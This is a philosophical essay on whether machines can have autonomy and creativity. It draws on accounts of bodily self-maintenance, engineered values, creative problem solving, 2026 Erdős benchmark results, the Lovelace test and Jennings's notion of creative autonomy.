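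This account has an advantage over attributing goals from outside. In Barandiaran's *Behavioral Adaptive Autonomy*, a process has a function if it helps keep the whole system going, so what counts as good or bad for the system depends on how it is organised, not on an observer's preferences. We can say that a cell is failing without asking what anybody wanted it for, whereas a drone that never leaves the ground is failing only relative to what someone wanted it to do.

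It is less clear whether a machine would have to build its own body to qualify. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa adopts a distinction between constitutive autonomy (how a system maintains itself) and behavioural autonomy (how it acts in its environment). In animals the two are connected but partly separate. Barandiaran points out that metabolism builds and maintains the nervous system and signals whether the animal is getting the matter and energy it needs, but does not determine which of many workable ways of behaving the animal should adopt. He therefore defines behavioural autonomy as keeping essential variables within the limits of survival by adjusting one's own behaviour, and he thinks simulations can model this without modelling metabolism in full.

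Di Paolo and Iizuka see no contradiction in building an autonomous machine. If an engineer specifies everything about a machine, its goals remain the engineer's. But an engineer could instead set up conditions in which a self-sustaining system forms. One behavioural sign of such a system, they add, is the open period that often follows when an animal reaches a goal or gives up on it. During this period, a chance event can start something new. For example, someone putting down a page hears a car horn, looks out of the window and decides to work in the garden. They present two simulated agents that model aspects of autonomy, and say that neither comes close to having it.

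An obvious objection is that engineers can simply add self-maintenance to a machine's instructions. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, sets out how to do this for reinforcement learners. The engineer gives each internal variable, such as battery charge or temperature, a preferred range and then subtracts a cost for leaving it:

*r* = *r*<sub>task</sub> − *λc*<sub>H</sub>

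Here *r*<sub>task</sub> is the reward for the task, *c*<sub>H</sub> is the penalty for leaving the preferred ranges, and *λ* sets how much that penalty counts. Suppose a delivery earns a drone 10 points but would run the battery down far enough to incur a penalty of 4. If *λ* is 1, the delivery is worth 6 points and the drone sets off. If *λ* is 3, it is worth −2 and the drone stays at the depot. By choosing *λ*, an engineer decides how much the drone appears to look after itself. Candia-Rivera accepts that systems of this kind have no existential concern for themselves.

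Defenders of the bodily account can agree, because this drone is not precarious in their sense. It would still be a drone if *λ* were 0. So the formula shows only that self-maintaining behaviour is not enough.

A more serious difficulty is that people have many goals that do nothing to maintain them. Someone on hunger strike is damaging her body for a goal that is clearly her own. Di Paolo and Iizuka allow for values that metabolism makes possible but does not determine, and they think that self-sustaining organisation can also occur in behaviour and social life. This is plausible, but it weakens the case against machines. If a goal can be someone's own without serving her body's needs, those needs are not what makes it hers, and anyone making that case has to explain why a machine would need a self-maintaining body to have goals of its own.

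Popa takes a stricter view, arguing that any goals an artificial system sets for itself are sub-goals of the ones people designed it to serve. She applies this even to future synthetic organisms that could reproduce, since scientists might have given them that ability only because it was cheaper than making each generation from scratch. But a creature made for someone else's purpose can still have goals of its own. Farmers breed sheep for wool, yet a sheep looking for grass is pursuing its own goal. Popa's argument works well for her main example, a program that monitors a user's mental health, because the program has no stake in the result.

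### Whether being engineered rules it out

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), the philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä argued that a robot's origin could prevent it from being autonomous, whatever it was able to do. They observed that when philosophers in debates about moral responsibility name a capacity that robots lack, roboticists reply that they will add it to the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore assumed that robots could have all these capacities. They imagined a robot with consciousness and emotions that reflects on its values and keeps the ones it finds best supported, and asked whether it would be responsible for what it did.

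They answer that it might not be, and rely on a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth has decided, after years of careful thought, that other things matter more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are alike in every relevant way. If he is right, the difference must be how they came to have their values. The case also challenges the account based on Frankfurt and Dworkin, since Beth endorses the desires that move her.

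Mele explains this by saying that Beth's new values are compelled. A value or preference is compelled if the agent cannot get rid of it and did not arrange to be in that position. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that every robot has at least one compelled preference. A robot needs some objective before it will do anything, including learn, so its makers have to supply one, such as a reward function. The robot cannot discard this objective, which influences everything it learns. This holds even if the robot learns to behave in ways its designers could not have predicted, so on their account a surprising solution does not make a machine autonomous.

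The usual objection is that people are also products of causes they did not choose, including their genes and upbringing. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that autonomy depends on the kind of cause, and that engineering is more like brainwashing than like growing up. They describe a soldier's son who adopts his father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about killing and ends up as a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could shed what its engineers gave it, as the son shed his father's values.

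The reply is weaker than it looks. The son gave up his values because killing began to trouble him, but he did not choose to be someone whom killing would trouble. He may have been as unable to discard that disposition as a robot is to discard its reward function. Hakli and Mäkelä cannot answer that evolution and upbringing do not count as sources of compulsion because they are not engineers. They follow Mele in holding that compulsion need not come from an agent, so by their definition many of the deepest human motives are also compelled.

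They could change the definition and require that another agent be responsible. It would then matter again that an engineer, unlike evolution, has purposes and can later rewrite what she installed. But the ability to rewrite a machine is a fact about the present. If the engineer permanently gave up access, the machine would no longer depend on her in that way, though its history would be unchanged.

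Beth's brainwashing is so disturbing largely because the dean destroyed values of her own, whereas a new robot has no earlier values to destroy. Mele extends his verdict to an agent whom a devil creates with fixed values, but the intuition is much less firm here, because the devil has not replaced any earlier values. The argument from history is more convincing when someone interferes with values an agent already has. If engineers ever built the robot that Hakli and Mäkelä imagine, and someone overwrote the values it had reached by years of reflection, that would closely resemble what the dean did to Beth.

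### Acting on reasons

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, takes nearly the opposite view of engineering. He considers behaviour autonomous when it can be explained both by physical causes, such as neurons or an algorithm, and by reasons that can reasonably be attributed to the agent. A mosquito's bite has only the first kind of explanation, because nobody can sensibly suppose that the mosquito thought about it. Hiccups also have only physical causes, but someone who holds her breath to stop them does so for a reason.

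Hooker gives the example of a housework robot that has not washed the dishes. When its owner asks why, it replies that its joints are beginning to rust and that a mechanic told it to avoid water until it has a protective coating. If the owner can routinely have conversations like this with the robot, she can reasonably regard it as an agent, even if she knows its program well enough to predict everything it does. Predictability therefore does not rule out autonomy, and the tosser's unpredictability was not evidence of it.

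Hooker thinks that people could build machines with whatever personality and goals they liked, provided the goals were ethical, and that the machines would still be autonomous because they would act on coherent reasons. He adds that nature and society predetermine people's reasons too, so he accepts the comparison with human beings that Hakli and Mäkelä try to resist.

The reasons a machine gives may have nothing to do with what it does. A program could produce a plausible excuse for any unwashed dish. Hooker requires that it be rational to explain the machine's behaviour by the reasons it gives, and the owner can check this by changing the facts. Suppose a robot says it won't wash dishes because it would rust, and a mechanic gives it a rustproof coating. If the robot then starts washing up, the concern about rust probably did explain its refusal, but if it invents a different excuse, the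 concern probably did not.

This problem is manageable, but Hooker's ethics causes a worse one. He argues that reasons must hold for anyone in the same position. Someone who lies because it is convenient must accept that everyone may do so, but if everyone did, nobody would believe the lies and lying would no longer be convenient. Hooker concludes that such reasons contradict themselves and cannot explain behaviour. On his account, unethical behaviour is therefore never autonomous, which is why he thinks an autonomous machine would be safe.

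Yet a swindler who plans a fraud for months and can justify every step to her accomplices plainly has reasons that explain what she did. Those reasons may fail a moral test, but that would make the fraud wrong, not involuntary. If we drop the moral requirement, the account covers the swindler, but then a machine that acts on reasons need not be ethical or safe.

Beth is also a problem for Hooker's account. After the brainwashing she can give excellent reasons for spending her evenings on philosophy, so by his standard she is as autonomous as Ann. The bodily account does not distinguish them either, since both are living people with the same needs. Only the argument from history explains what is wrong in Beth's case, though it goes too far in treating all engineering as brainwashing.

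The robot with the curtain rod could pass Hooker's test for its choice of means. It could explain that its arm was too short and the rod was longer, and its owner could check this by fitting a longer arm. If she asked why it wanted the ball, the robot might answer only that she had told it to fetch the ball. A person fetching a ball for a friend might give the same answer, but could usually also explain why she does things for her friend, and perhaps when she would refuse.

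## Creative problem solving in machines

When the household robot swept out the ball with a curtain rod, it used a method that it did not have when it started. Many machines produce answers that nobody gave them using only the methods they started with. A route planner may suggest a journey that no one has ever driven, but it builds every journey from roads and turns already in its map.

Gizzi, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, make the difference exact. They call any state or action that an agent can represent a concept, and the set of its concepts its conceptual space, *C*. In creative problem solving, the agent has a goal that it cannot reach with *C*, and it works on *C* until it discovers a concept that lets it reach the goal:

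*C′* = *f*(*C*), where *C′* ⊈ *C*.

Here *f* is whatever method the agent uses to get from the old space, *C*, to the new one, *C′*, which must contain at least one concept that *C* lacks. In their example, a robot has to leave a room with the lights off, but the lights stay off only while something presses a switch. The robot knows how to push a box onto empty floor. It solves the problem if it discovers that it can also push the box onto the switch.

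### A robot, a gap and a plank

Suppose a robot stands at B, on the near edge of a gap one metre wide, and its goal is to be at C, on the far edge. Behind it, at A, lies a two-metre plank that is strong enough to carry it. The robot knows three actions:

- drive from one place to another, if a continuous surface connects them
- pick up the plank, if it lies on the floor where the robot is
- put the plank down on the floor where the robot is.

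Floor connects A and B, but nothing connects B and C. The robot searches for a plan by trying every possible action in every state it finds.

| State | Robot | Plank | How the robot gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at B | at A | starting state |
| 2 | at A | at A | drives from state 1 |
| 3 | at A | carried | picks up the plank in state 2 |
| 4 | at B | carried | drives from state 3 |
| 5 | at B | at B | puts down the plank in state 4 |
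| 6 | at A | at B | drives from state 5 |

Every further action leads back to one of these six states, and the robot is not at C in any of them, so no sequence of the three actions will get it across. An ordinary planner would report failure at this point.

Gizzi and colleagues call this point the impasse. A period of incubation follows, in which the agent loosens its description of the problem and generates new concepts. One technique in their survey, developed by Levihn and Christensen, works backwards from a failed action to the properties an object would need to make that action possible. Our robot cannot drive from B to C because no surface connects them, so it needs something rigid and more than a metre long. The plank qualifies, but the robot only knows how to put it down on the floor where it is standing. The robot drops that restriction in a simulation, slides the plank out over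 the gap, and finds that the far end comes to rest at C. It now has a fourth action:

- lay the plank across the gap, if the robot is at B and carrying it, so that the plank connects B and C.

It searches again and finds a plan, which Gizzi and colleagues call the insight:

1. Drive from B to A.
2. Pick up the plank.
3. Drive from A to B.
4. Lay the plank across the gap.
5. Drive from B to C.

The robot gained a fourth action, which let it reach new states. The last step is the old driving action, now possible because the plank connects the two edges. Both searches had the same goal, being at C, and the robot looked for a new action only because it still had that goal. Fetching the plank was a new goal, but an instrumental one. If nobody suggested the plank, the robot showed executive autonomy. The physicist David Deutsch doubts that anyone could hold a general problem solver to a fixed goal,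 but this robot is far from general.

### Problems that only look impossible

In *The MacGyver Test*, Sarathy and Scheutz (2017) proposed testing machines for the resourcefulness of MacGyver, a 1980s television hero who got out of danger with paper clips and rubber bands. They intended the test as a practical alternative to the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation. They thought that rescue robots and home helpers would need this resourcefulness to become "ultimately autonomous". In their view, then, creativity helps a machine manage without assistance, which is a weaker claim than saying that a creative machine governs itself.

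A year later, Sarathy and Scheutz (2018) gave a formal definition in *MacGyver Problems*. An agent's world contains everything it could perceive and do with its sensors and motors. Its subdomain is the part of that world it is currently aware of. In a MacGyver problem, the agent can reach the goal in its world but not in its subdomain. The robot at the gap had such a problem, since its arm had always been able to lay the plank across. If the plank had been half a metre long and the robot had had nothing else to use, the task would have been impossible, and so not a MacGyver problem.

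A stuck agent cannot easily tell which of these situations it is in. Sarathy and Scheutz state that a computer can in principle decide whether a problem is a MacGyver problem, but that doing so is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description. They conclude that agents need heuristics, or rules of thumb, and that no single heuristic will work for every MacGyver problem.

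Gizzi and colleagues' definition is broader because it also covers agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent might push the plank around until it happened to fall across the gap, though this could take a very long time in a cluttered room.

Neither definition requires the agent to work alone. Sarathy and Scheutz let the agent extend its subdomain by observing, examining itself, or receiving advice or an instruction. If the owner says "lay the plank across", the robot can solve its MacGyver problem using a method the owner supplied. So the first premise of the argument from creativity, that a creative problem solver finds solutions its directors did not specify, is not true by definition, and someone has to check in each case where the new action came from.

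We can't check this just by watching the robot. IEEE Spectrum's *MacGyver Robots Use Their Environment to Solve Problems* describes HRP-2, a humanoid robot that dropped a board across two platforms and walked over it. HRP-2 already had information about the board, including that it would hold the robot's weight, and a planner computed the rest. If HRP-2's known actions included laying the board across a gap, this was ordinary planning, even though it looked just like what our robot did.

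Whether a robot counts as solving a problem creatively also depends on how an engineer writes down its actions. Suppose our robot's third action had been "put the plank down in any position where it will stay". Laying the plank across the gap would have been one case of a known action, so the first search would have succeeded and the robot would have discovered nothing. This dependence doesn't invalidate the definition, since whether an idea is new to a person also depends on what she already knew. But it makes the definition very hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can list the concepts the model starts with.

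Researchers can test creative problem solving with problems in which the usual answer fails. *MacGyver* (2023) is a set of about 1,600 problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects. People find them difficult because of functional fixedness, the habit of seeing an object only in its normal role. Language models of the time often proposed physically infeasible steps. They did better when prompted to check each step, or to explore what every tool could do before settling on a plan. Researchers can also use problems that nobody has solved.

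### Three kinds of creativity, and processes without an end

Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within an existing conceptual space, her term for the rules that define what is possible in a field. Writing a good new sonnet is an example. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, making previously inconceivable ideas possible. Geometers did this when they gave up Euclid's assumption that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point outside it.

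It is unclear which kind of creativity the robot at the gap displayed. Putting a familiar plank to an unfamiliar use sounds combinational. But if the robot's conceptual space was its list of three actions, it also changed that space, which could make the solution transformational. This reading fits Sarathy and Scheutz's idea of going beyond an agent's present knowledge, which they base on Boden's distinction between exploring and transforming. The solution changed nothing in engineering, however, since people have been laying planks across ditches for thousands of years. Whether an idea is transformational therefore depends on whose space we mean. Critics who deny that machines have transformational creativity usually mean the space of a whole human field, which is a much higher standard than Gizzi and colleagues set.

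An agent can be creative in any of these ways once and then stop, as the robot does when it gets to C. An open-ended process keeps producing new problems or solutions with no fixed end point. Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define this relative to an observer who watches a system's products appear one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting product *T* after seeing the first *t* products. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable:

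- Novel: for a fixed *t*, however far ahead *T* is, there is a still later product that the observer can expect to predict even less well.
- Learnable: for a fixed *T*, the observer's expected error falls as *t* rises.

Solving a fixed list of problems may take a great deal of creativity, but it does not show that a process is open-ended. The agent in Little-Zoo chose its exercises from a fixed list, so it would eventually have run out of new ones. A mathematician who keeps finding new questions is a better candidate. A machine that prints random digits is not open-ended, because seeing more digits does not help anyone predict the next one. A clock is not open-ended either, because anyone who has watched it for a day can predict it equally well for next week and next year.

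### Mathematics and research in 2026

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a list of this kind on 1 September. The list has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time, no internet access and no human help.

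In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. The paper puts the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during the same run, but that cost $405 and did not count. Further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

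By 29 October, people and machines had already solved 17 of the 68 problems on the list, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. They were not produced under Epoch AI's fixed budget, so they do not show how often a model succeeds or at what cost.

One of Astra's five solutions was a proof of the 1962 Erdős–Sós conjecture. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some pairs of them, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture is that if a graph has *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges, it contains every tree with *k* points, for any *k* up to *n*. In the easy case of *k* = 3, this means that if there are more than five handshakes between different pairs in a group of ten people, somebody must have shaken hands with two others.

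Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. Put the points of the graph in some order, then pick a later point that shares an edge with the first one. If the graph has *m* edges, there are exactly 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ways to do this. An argument by induction shows that if some tree with *k* points is missing from the graph, there are at most (*k* − 2)*n*! ways. In such a graph, then,

2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!, and so *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2.

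A graph with more edges than this must therefore contain the tree. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the proof as surprisingly short and elegant. It counts one thing in two ways, a standard method in this part of mathematics, so it looks like exploratory creativity, in which known methods lead to an argument that people had missed for sixty years.

They are cautious about calling such ideas new. A small change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem, and experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. But no complete solution was available for Astra to memorise. On another problem, its four successful attempts appear to contain three different arguments, which suggests that it was not replaying a stored proof.

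All of this concerns the means of reaching a given goal. Astra worked without guidance, but people chose the conjectures, the budget and the test for success. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, "not to find them", and that Erdős was celebrated as much for his questions as for his theorems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to work out what a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) should state than to prove it. A model that proves an open conjecture presumably has to find some lemmas too, but those are instrumental goals, like fetching the plank.

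OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in its own research. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that, by the company's own measurements, it had an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

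The intern's freedom over means was also limited. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. This is weaker evidence, because a one-sentence decision about what to study next may take thousands of lines of code to carry out. Finding out whether agents were beginning to set the agenda would require tracing where the decisions came from.

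### Whether the results are creative

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, think much of the dispute over machine creativity comes from two uses of the word "creativity". On a functionalist view, we judge creativity by the product, which has to be new, surprising and valuable. On an ontological view, we also ask how the product was made and what its maker is like. Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude that agents built on language models are creative in the functionalist sense, though only in the combinational and exploratory ways, and lack much of what the ontological sense requires.

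The case for the first half of that verdict has become stronger. In April 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reported on a solution that used Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. The mathematician Terence Tao thought it revealed a previously undescribed connection between these processes and the anatomy of integers, the study of how whole numbers break up into primes. Kevin Barreto called the technique a creative step that people had overlooked for years, but he was about to join OpenAI, so Tao's comment carries more weight. In Boden's terms, connecting two known fields is combinational creativity, which can be very valuable.

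Franceschelli and Musolesi have two main reasons for denying that agents are capable of transformational creativity. The first is that a language model chooses each step by predicting what is likely to come next, based on what it learned from human text. It uses the same kind of prediction even when it writes itself a new tool, so they think the model stays within what people have already conceived.

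This argument is weaker than it looks. A long series of individually likely steps can end in a result nobody has reached before, as a long calculation often does. Developers also train models further by rewarding correct answers, even ones a person would be unlikely to write, and Franceschelli and Musolesi concede that such training could move a model away from what it learned from people.

Their second reason is that agents' results, they argue, fall between or beyond the examples the agents have seen, but do not introduce a new dimension along which examples could vary. To do that, a machine that had only ever seen figures drawn on flat paper would have to conceive of depth. This reason is better than the first, and none of Astra's five solutions clearly meets the standard. However, Franceschelli and Musolesi concede that there may be no systematic test for transformational creativity,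 and suggest that we might recognise it only when an agent invents something like a new geometry. Their claim is therefore a reasonable reading of the record so far, but it has not been shown that agents are incapable of such creativity.

Franceschelli and Musolesi find three ontological gaps in the agents: the agents have no interest of their own in the task, their experience does not change the underlying model, and they do not act intentionally. Franceschelli and Musolesi observe that an agent may decide what to do next but cannot refuse to respond. The agents on the simulated island that replied with only a full stop came close to refusing, but a full stop is still a response. Franceschelli and Musolesi attribute all three gaps to a lack of consciousness, which they consider central to acting intentionally.

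If being creative requires motives and intentions of one's own, a creative machine would have much of what goal autonomy involves. But showing that a machine was creative in this sense would require first showing that it had those motives and intentions, so the argument from creativity to autonomy would be largely circular. The functionalist sense of creativity avoids this problem, because mathematicians can check and admire a proof without knowing anything about the inner life of whatever produced it. For the same reason, the proof is not evidence of where the goal came from.

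Franceschelli and Musolesi grant that agents have gained one part of the creative process, since they can now evaluate an answer and try again before returning it. Astra could do this for up to 72 hours on each conjecture. Epoch AI still chose the final test, a proof checker, and kept it in a separate container that the model could not reach.

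## Whether original work requires independent standards

GPT-6 Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture was new, but it had to satisfy a checker that Astra could not change. Some people would say that work done to order, by a standard someone else chose, is not the machine's own. Ada Lovelace raised the best-known doubt of this kind in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

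Lovelace's objection and the argument from creativity both rest on the assumption that a machine cannot originate something while doing what people ordered. Lovelace concluded that the engine originated nothing because it followed orders, while those who argue from creativity conclude that nobody directed the machine because its work is original. Both inferences fail if people can order a machine to find something without knowing what it will find, as Epoch AI did when it gave Astra a conjecture.

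### Surprise

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in a paper on whether machines can think, answered a version of Lovelace's objection on which a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out what they would do, or had done so carelessly. For example, he might assume that the voltage in two places was the same, forget that he had assumed it, and be surprised by the result of his experiment. He suggested that people who think machines cannot surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

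This is a good answer to the claim about surprise, but it doesn't help show that machines are independent. Turing said he was surprised because of what he had failed to calculate. Similarly, someone who doubles a grain of rice 64 times on a pocket calculator may be astonished to get more than 18 quintillion grains, though the calculator did exactly what she told it to. Turing also described a small program he had set up on a computer in Manchester, which took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict new ones, though a person who knew the program's rules could predict them.

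Turing answered the complaint that machines never do anything "really new" by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by a teacher, or come from following well-known general principles. If teaching disqualified a machine's work, it would disqualify nearly all human work too. But this defence makes originality weaker evidence of independence, because it allows a machine to produce original work while depending heavily on its teachers.

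Later in the paper, Turing compared an idea put into a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. The disturbance dies away in a small pile but keeps growing in a large enough one. He thought most minds produce less than one idea in reply to each idea they receive, but in a few, one idea may grow into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same. The comparison suggests that how much a machine adds to what people gave it is a better measure of originality than surprise, though somebody still has to put in the first idea.

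### What a designer cannot explain

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), complained that the Turing test had led programmers to build machines that merely trick people. Their alternative depends on a relation between a machine, its output and its designer. As *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) sets it out, a machine passes if:

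1. it produces some output
2. the output results from processes that the machine could repeat
3. the designer cannot explain how the machine produced it.

The second condition excludes one-off accidents, such as a loose wire. According to *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Franceschelli and Musolesi, the third requires that neither the designer nor anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain the output by appealing to the machine's architecture, knowledge base and core functions. A machine does not pass merely because its programmer is tired or hurried, as Turing sometimes was.

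*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014), by Mark Riedl, reports the objection that no machine could pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build the machine could also explain its output, given enough time. The objection also covers machines that learn, since the designer could work out what data the machine would have needed.

Whether that objection succeeds depends on how much detail an explanation needs. If designers need only say that a network learned from certain examples by a certain method, they can explain everything it produces, and no network passes. If they have to trace how millions of connections led to one output, many networks pass easily. A large spam filter may then pass by sending one email to the junk folder for reasons its makers cannot reconstruct. Yet they chose its task, examples and standard of success,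 and it has no independence in any of these.

The test also gives different results for identical programs. Suppose an expert and a beginner each assemble the same drawing program, the beginner by copying code he does not understand. Only the expert can explain the drawings, so only the beginner's program passes, though the two are equally independent. A decision can also be someone's own even if another person can explain it. For example, a woman's oldest friend may be able to explain exactly why she chose to leave her job.

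*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) observes that generative models trained without supervision come closer to passing because no human expert is behind each output. It also requires the machine to distinguish itself from its creator and claim the work as its own. A machine can easily print "I made this" under each picture, so the claim would need some support from how the machine works.

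Riedl's own test drops the requirement that the designer be unable to explain the machine's output. A human evaluator asks for a type of work, such as a story, states criteria for it in ordinary language, and judges the result. The evaluator can keep setting challenges until the machine fails. This is much easier to apply, and it may measure ability well. But a machine passes by meeting other people's standards, so passing cannot show whether it has standards of its own.

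### Standards that change without orders

Developers of creative software face the suspicion that the creativity is really theirs. Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, proposed that they could answer it by building a system with creative autonomy, which has three requirements:

- Autonomous evaluation: the system can judge how much it likes a creation without seeking outside opinions.
- Autonomous change: it starts and guides changes to its standards, and nobody explicitly directs when or how.
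- Non-randomness: neither its judgements nor its changes of standard are purely random.

Suppose a programmer gives a melody-composing program the rule that large leaps between notes are ugly. If the program applies the rule by itself, it has autonomous evaluation. The standard may come from someone else, and the program may ask for opinions at other times, as long as it consults nobody while forming its own. Jennings later compared a system with only this kind of autonomy to an apprentice who slavishly follows a master's taste.

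Autonomous change is harder. Outside events may prompt and guide a change, but the program must decide for itself when to change and whether its new standards are acceptable. It also cannot apply a fixed transformation to another person's standards, because a composer program that approved whatever its teacher rejected would depend on the teacher as completely as one that agreed with her. The last requirement stops a program from qualifying by choosing at random, though it may use chance to settle a conflict between standards or to try small variations on them.

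Astra could not change what counts as a proof in this way. Nobody would want it to, since relaxing the rules of logic whenever a proof fails does not make a mathematician more creative. So a machine can do original work in the ordinary sense, producing something new and valuable, without changing the standard people judge it by. Independent standards matter more in music or painting, where part of the achievement may be finding a new way for a work to be good.

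### How a program could acquire a taste

Jennings sketched a system that begins with no standards of its own and learns from critics. A critic can score a melody, change it into a version she prefers, or explain what is wrong with it. From these exchanges the program builds a model of each critic's taste and a model of the typical critic's taste. It also tracks its affinity for each critic, meaning how much it likes them, using rules Jennings borrowed from human psychology. Affinity might at first be higher for critics who are nearby, popular or similar to the program, and later for those who are familiar or who praise its work.

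At first the program's opinion is a blend of the opinions it expects from its critics, weighted toward the critics it likes. It also keeps a record of its successes, especially melodies that scored unexpectedly well with a critic it likes, and does not allow a large fall in its average opinion of them. Jennings calls this being "proud" of past work.

He doesn't specify how the program combines opinions, but a weighted average can illustrate how the parts interact. Suppose the program has three critics and one melody in its record, which its favourite critic, Ana, praised. When she condemns a very similar melody, the program has to revise its model of her taste.

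| Critic | Affinity | Expected score before | Expected score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Carla | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Program's own opinion | | 0.71 | 0.41 |

The program must represent Ana's taste accurately, so it cannot ignore what she said. If it also cannot accept an average below 0.6, it can add a standard of its own. It might detect that the melody ends on an unresolved chord and adopt the rule that such endings are good. If this rule scores the melody at 0.9 and counts for half of the program's evaluation, the melody's score recovers to about 0.66. The rule also changes how the program rates other work. It now gives 0.6 to a new melody with the same kind of ending, although none of the three critics likes that melody and each would score it at 0.3.

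Jennings suggests two other ways for a program to acquire standards. In the first, somebody asks the program to justify an opinion. People who have to say why they preferred one of several identical products will invent a reason, and a program whose language cannot fully express its standards would also give an inaccurate one. If it stored that reason as a standard, its taste would drift away from its critics'. In the second, the program keeps its views fairly close to those of several critics it rates highly. When one of them changes her mind, the program moves only part of the way toward her new view because it also stays close to the others.

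These mechanisms are ingenious and could plausibly produce an unusual taste. But the programmer decided that the program should protect its record, just as an engineer supplies the motivations of a machine that generates its own goals. Jennings can reply that the programmer did not choose the rule about unresolved chords or decide when the program should adopt it. This satisfies his definition, which excludes explicit direction but does not require the system to have designed itself. However, his proposal was a sketch, and he said it had yet to be demonstrated empirically.

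### One critic, or none

With a single critic, the program's model of the typical critic is the same as its model of that critic, so its opinions can only repeat that model. Adding the three mechanisms would not help much, because the critic could exploit each one. She could give extreme and inconsistent scores until the program had to adopt a new rule to defend its record. She could keep asking it to justify itself, which would change its standards a little each time, and stop when she liked the result. A program that tried to stay close to her would just follow her. Jennings compares the resulting standards to a reflection of the critic in a fun-house mirror.

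If a program has many critics, one critic's opinion might cancel another's, or small changes might accumulate until one more makes the program revise its standards. No single critic could easily predict or cause the revision. Jennings thinks groups of these programs might develop clusters of similar styles, with no one program leading.

Jennings argues more convincingly that a program with one critic lacks autonomy than that a program with many critics has it. Having many critics makes a program hard for anyone to control, but it does not follow that the program controls itself. The critics could also agree among themselves and act as a single critic. Jennings later granted that it is an open philosophical question whether changing without direct manipulation amounts to autonomy, and that his mechanisms would change a program's standards more by accident than on purpose.

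Jennings rejects the idea of sealing a system off so that nobody could accuse its programmer of secretly guiding it. People create among teachers, rivals and audiences, he argues, and nobody thinks less of their creativity for it. He later added that a sealed program's future would in a sense be settled in advance, since the probabilities of all its possible changes would be fixed before it started, and that the program might drift so far from everyone else that nobody took its work seriously. The first point is less convincing than the second, because the probabilities for a whole society of programs could be just as fixed. Sealing a program off would also prevent interference only after it started, leaving in place the standards and rules of change that the programmer had already put in.

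### A composer that cannot refuse

The distinction between autonomous evaluation and autonomous change in creative autonomy resembles the one between executive and goal autonomy. A system with autonomous evaluation applies standards that came from elsewhere, much as one with executive autonomy pursues a goal that did. Autonomous change then looks like freedom over goals, though Jennings later denied that they are the same. He argued that a program that composes according to tastes it reached independently is no less impressive if it cannot refuse its operator's request for a jovial melody.

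This concession seriously weakens the inference from creativity to goal autonomy. The program could meet all three of his requirements and still compose whatever its operator ordered, for as long as she liked. If she ordered a jovial melody, its taste would affect only which one she got. Similarly, a court composer could have had highly original taste and still had to write whatever his prince commanded.

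A system can have creative autonomy without making anything. It could be a critic that judges other people's melodies and revises its standards over the years, and Jennings sees little point in attributing goals to such a critic. Conversely, a program could turn down every commission without having any aesthetic standards of its own. Independence over standards is therefore a fourth kind of independence to look for in a machine, besides independence over means, goals and limits.

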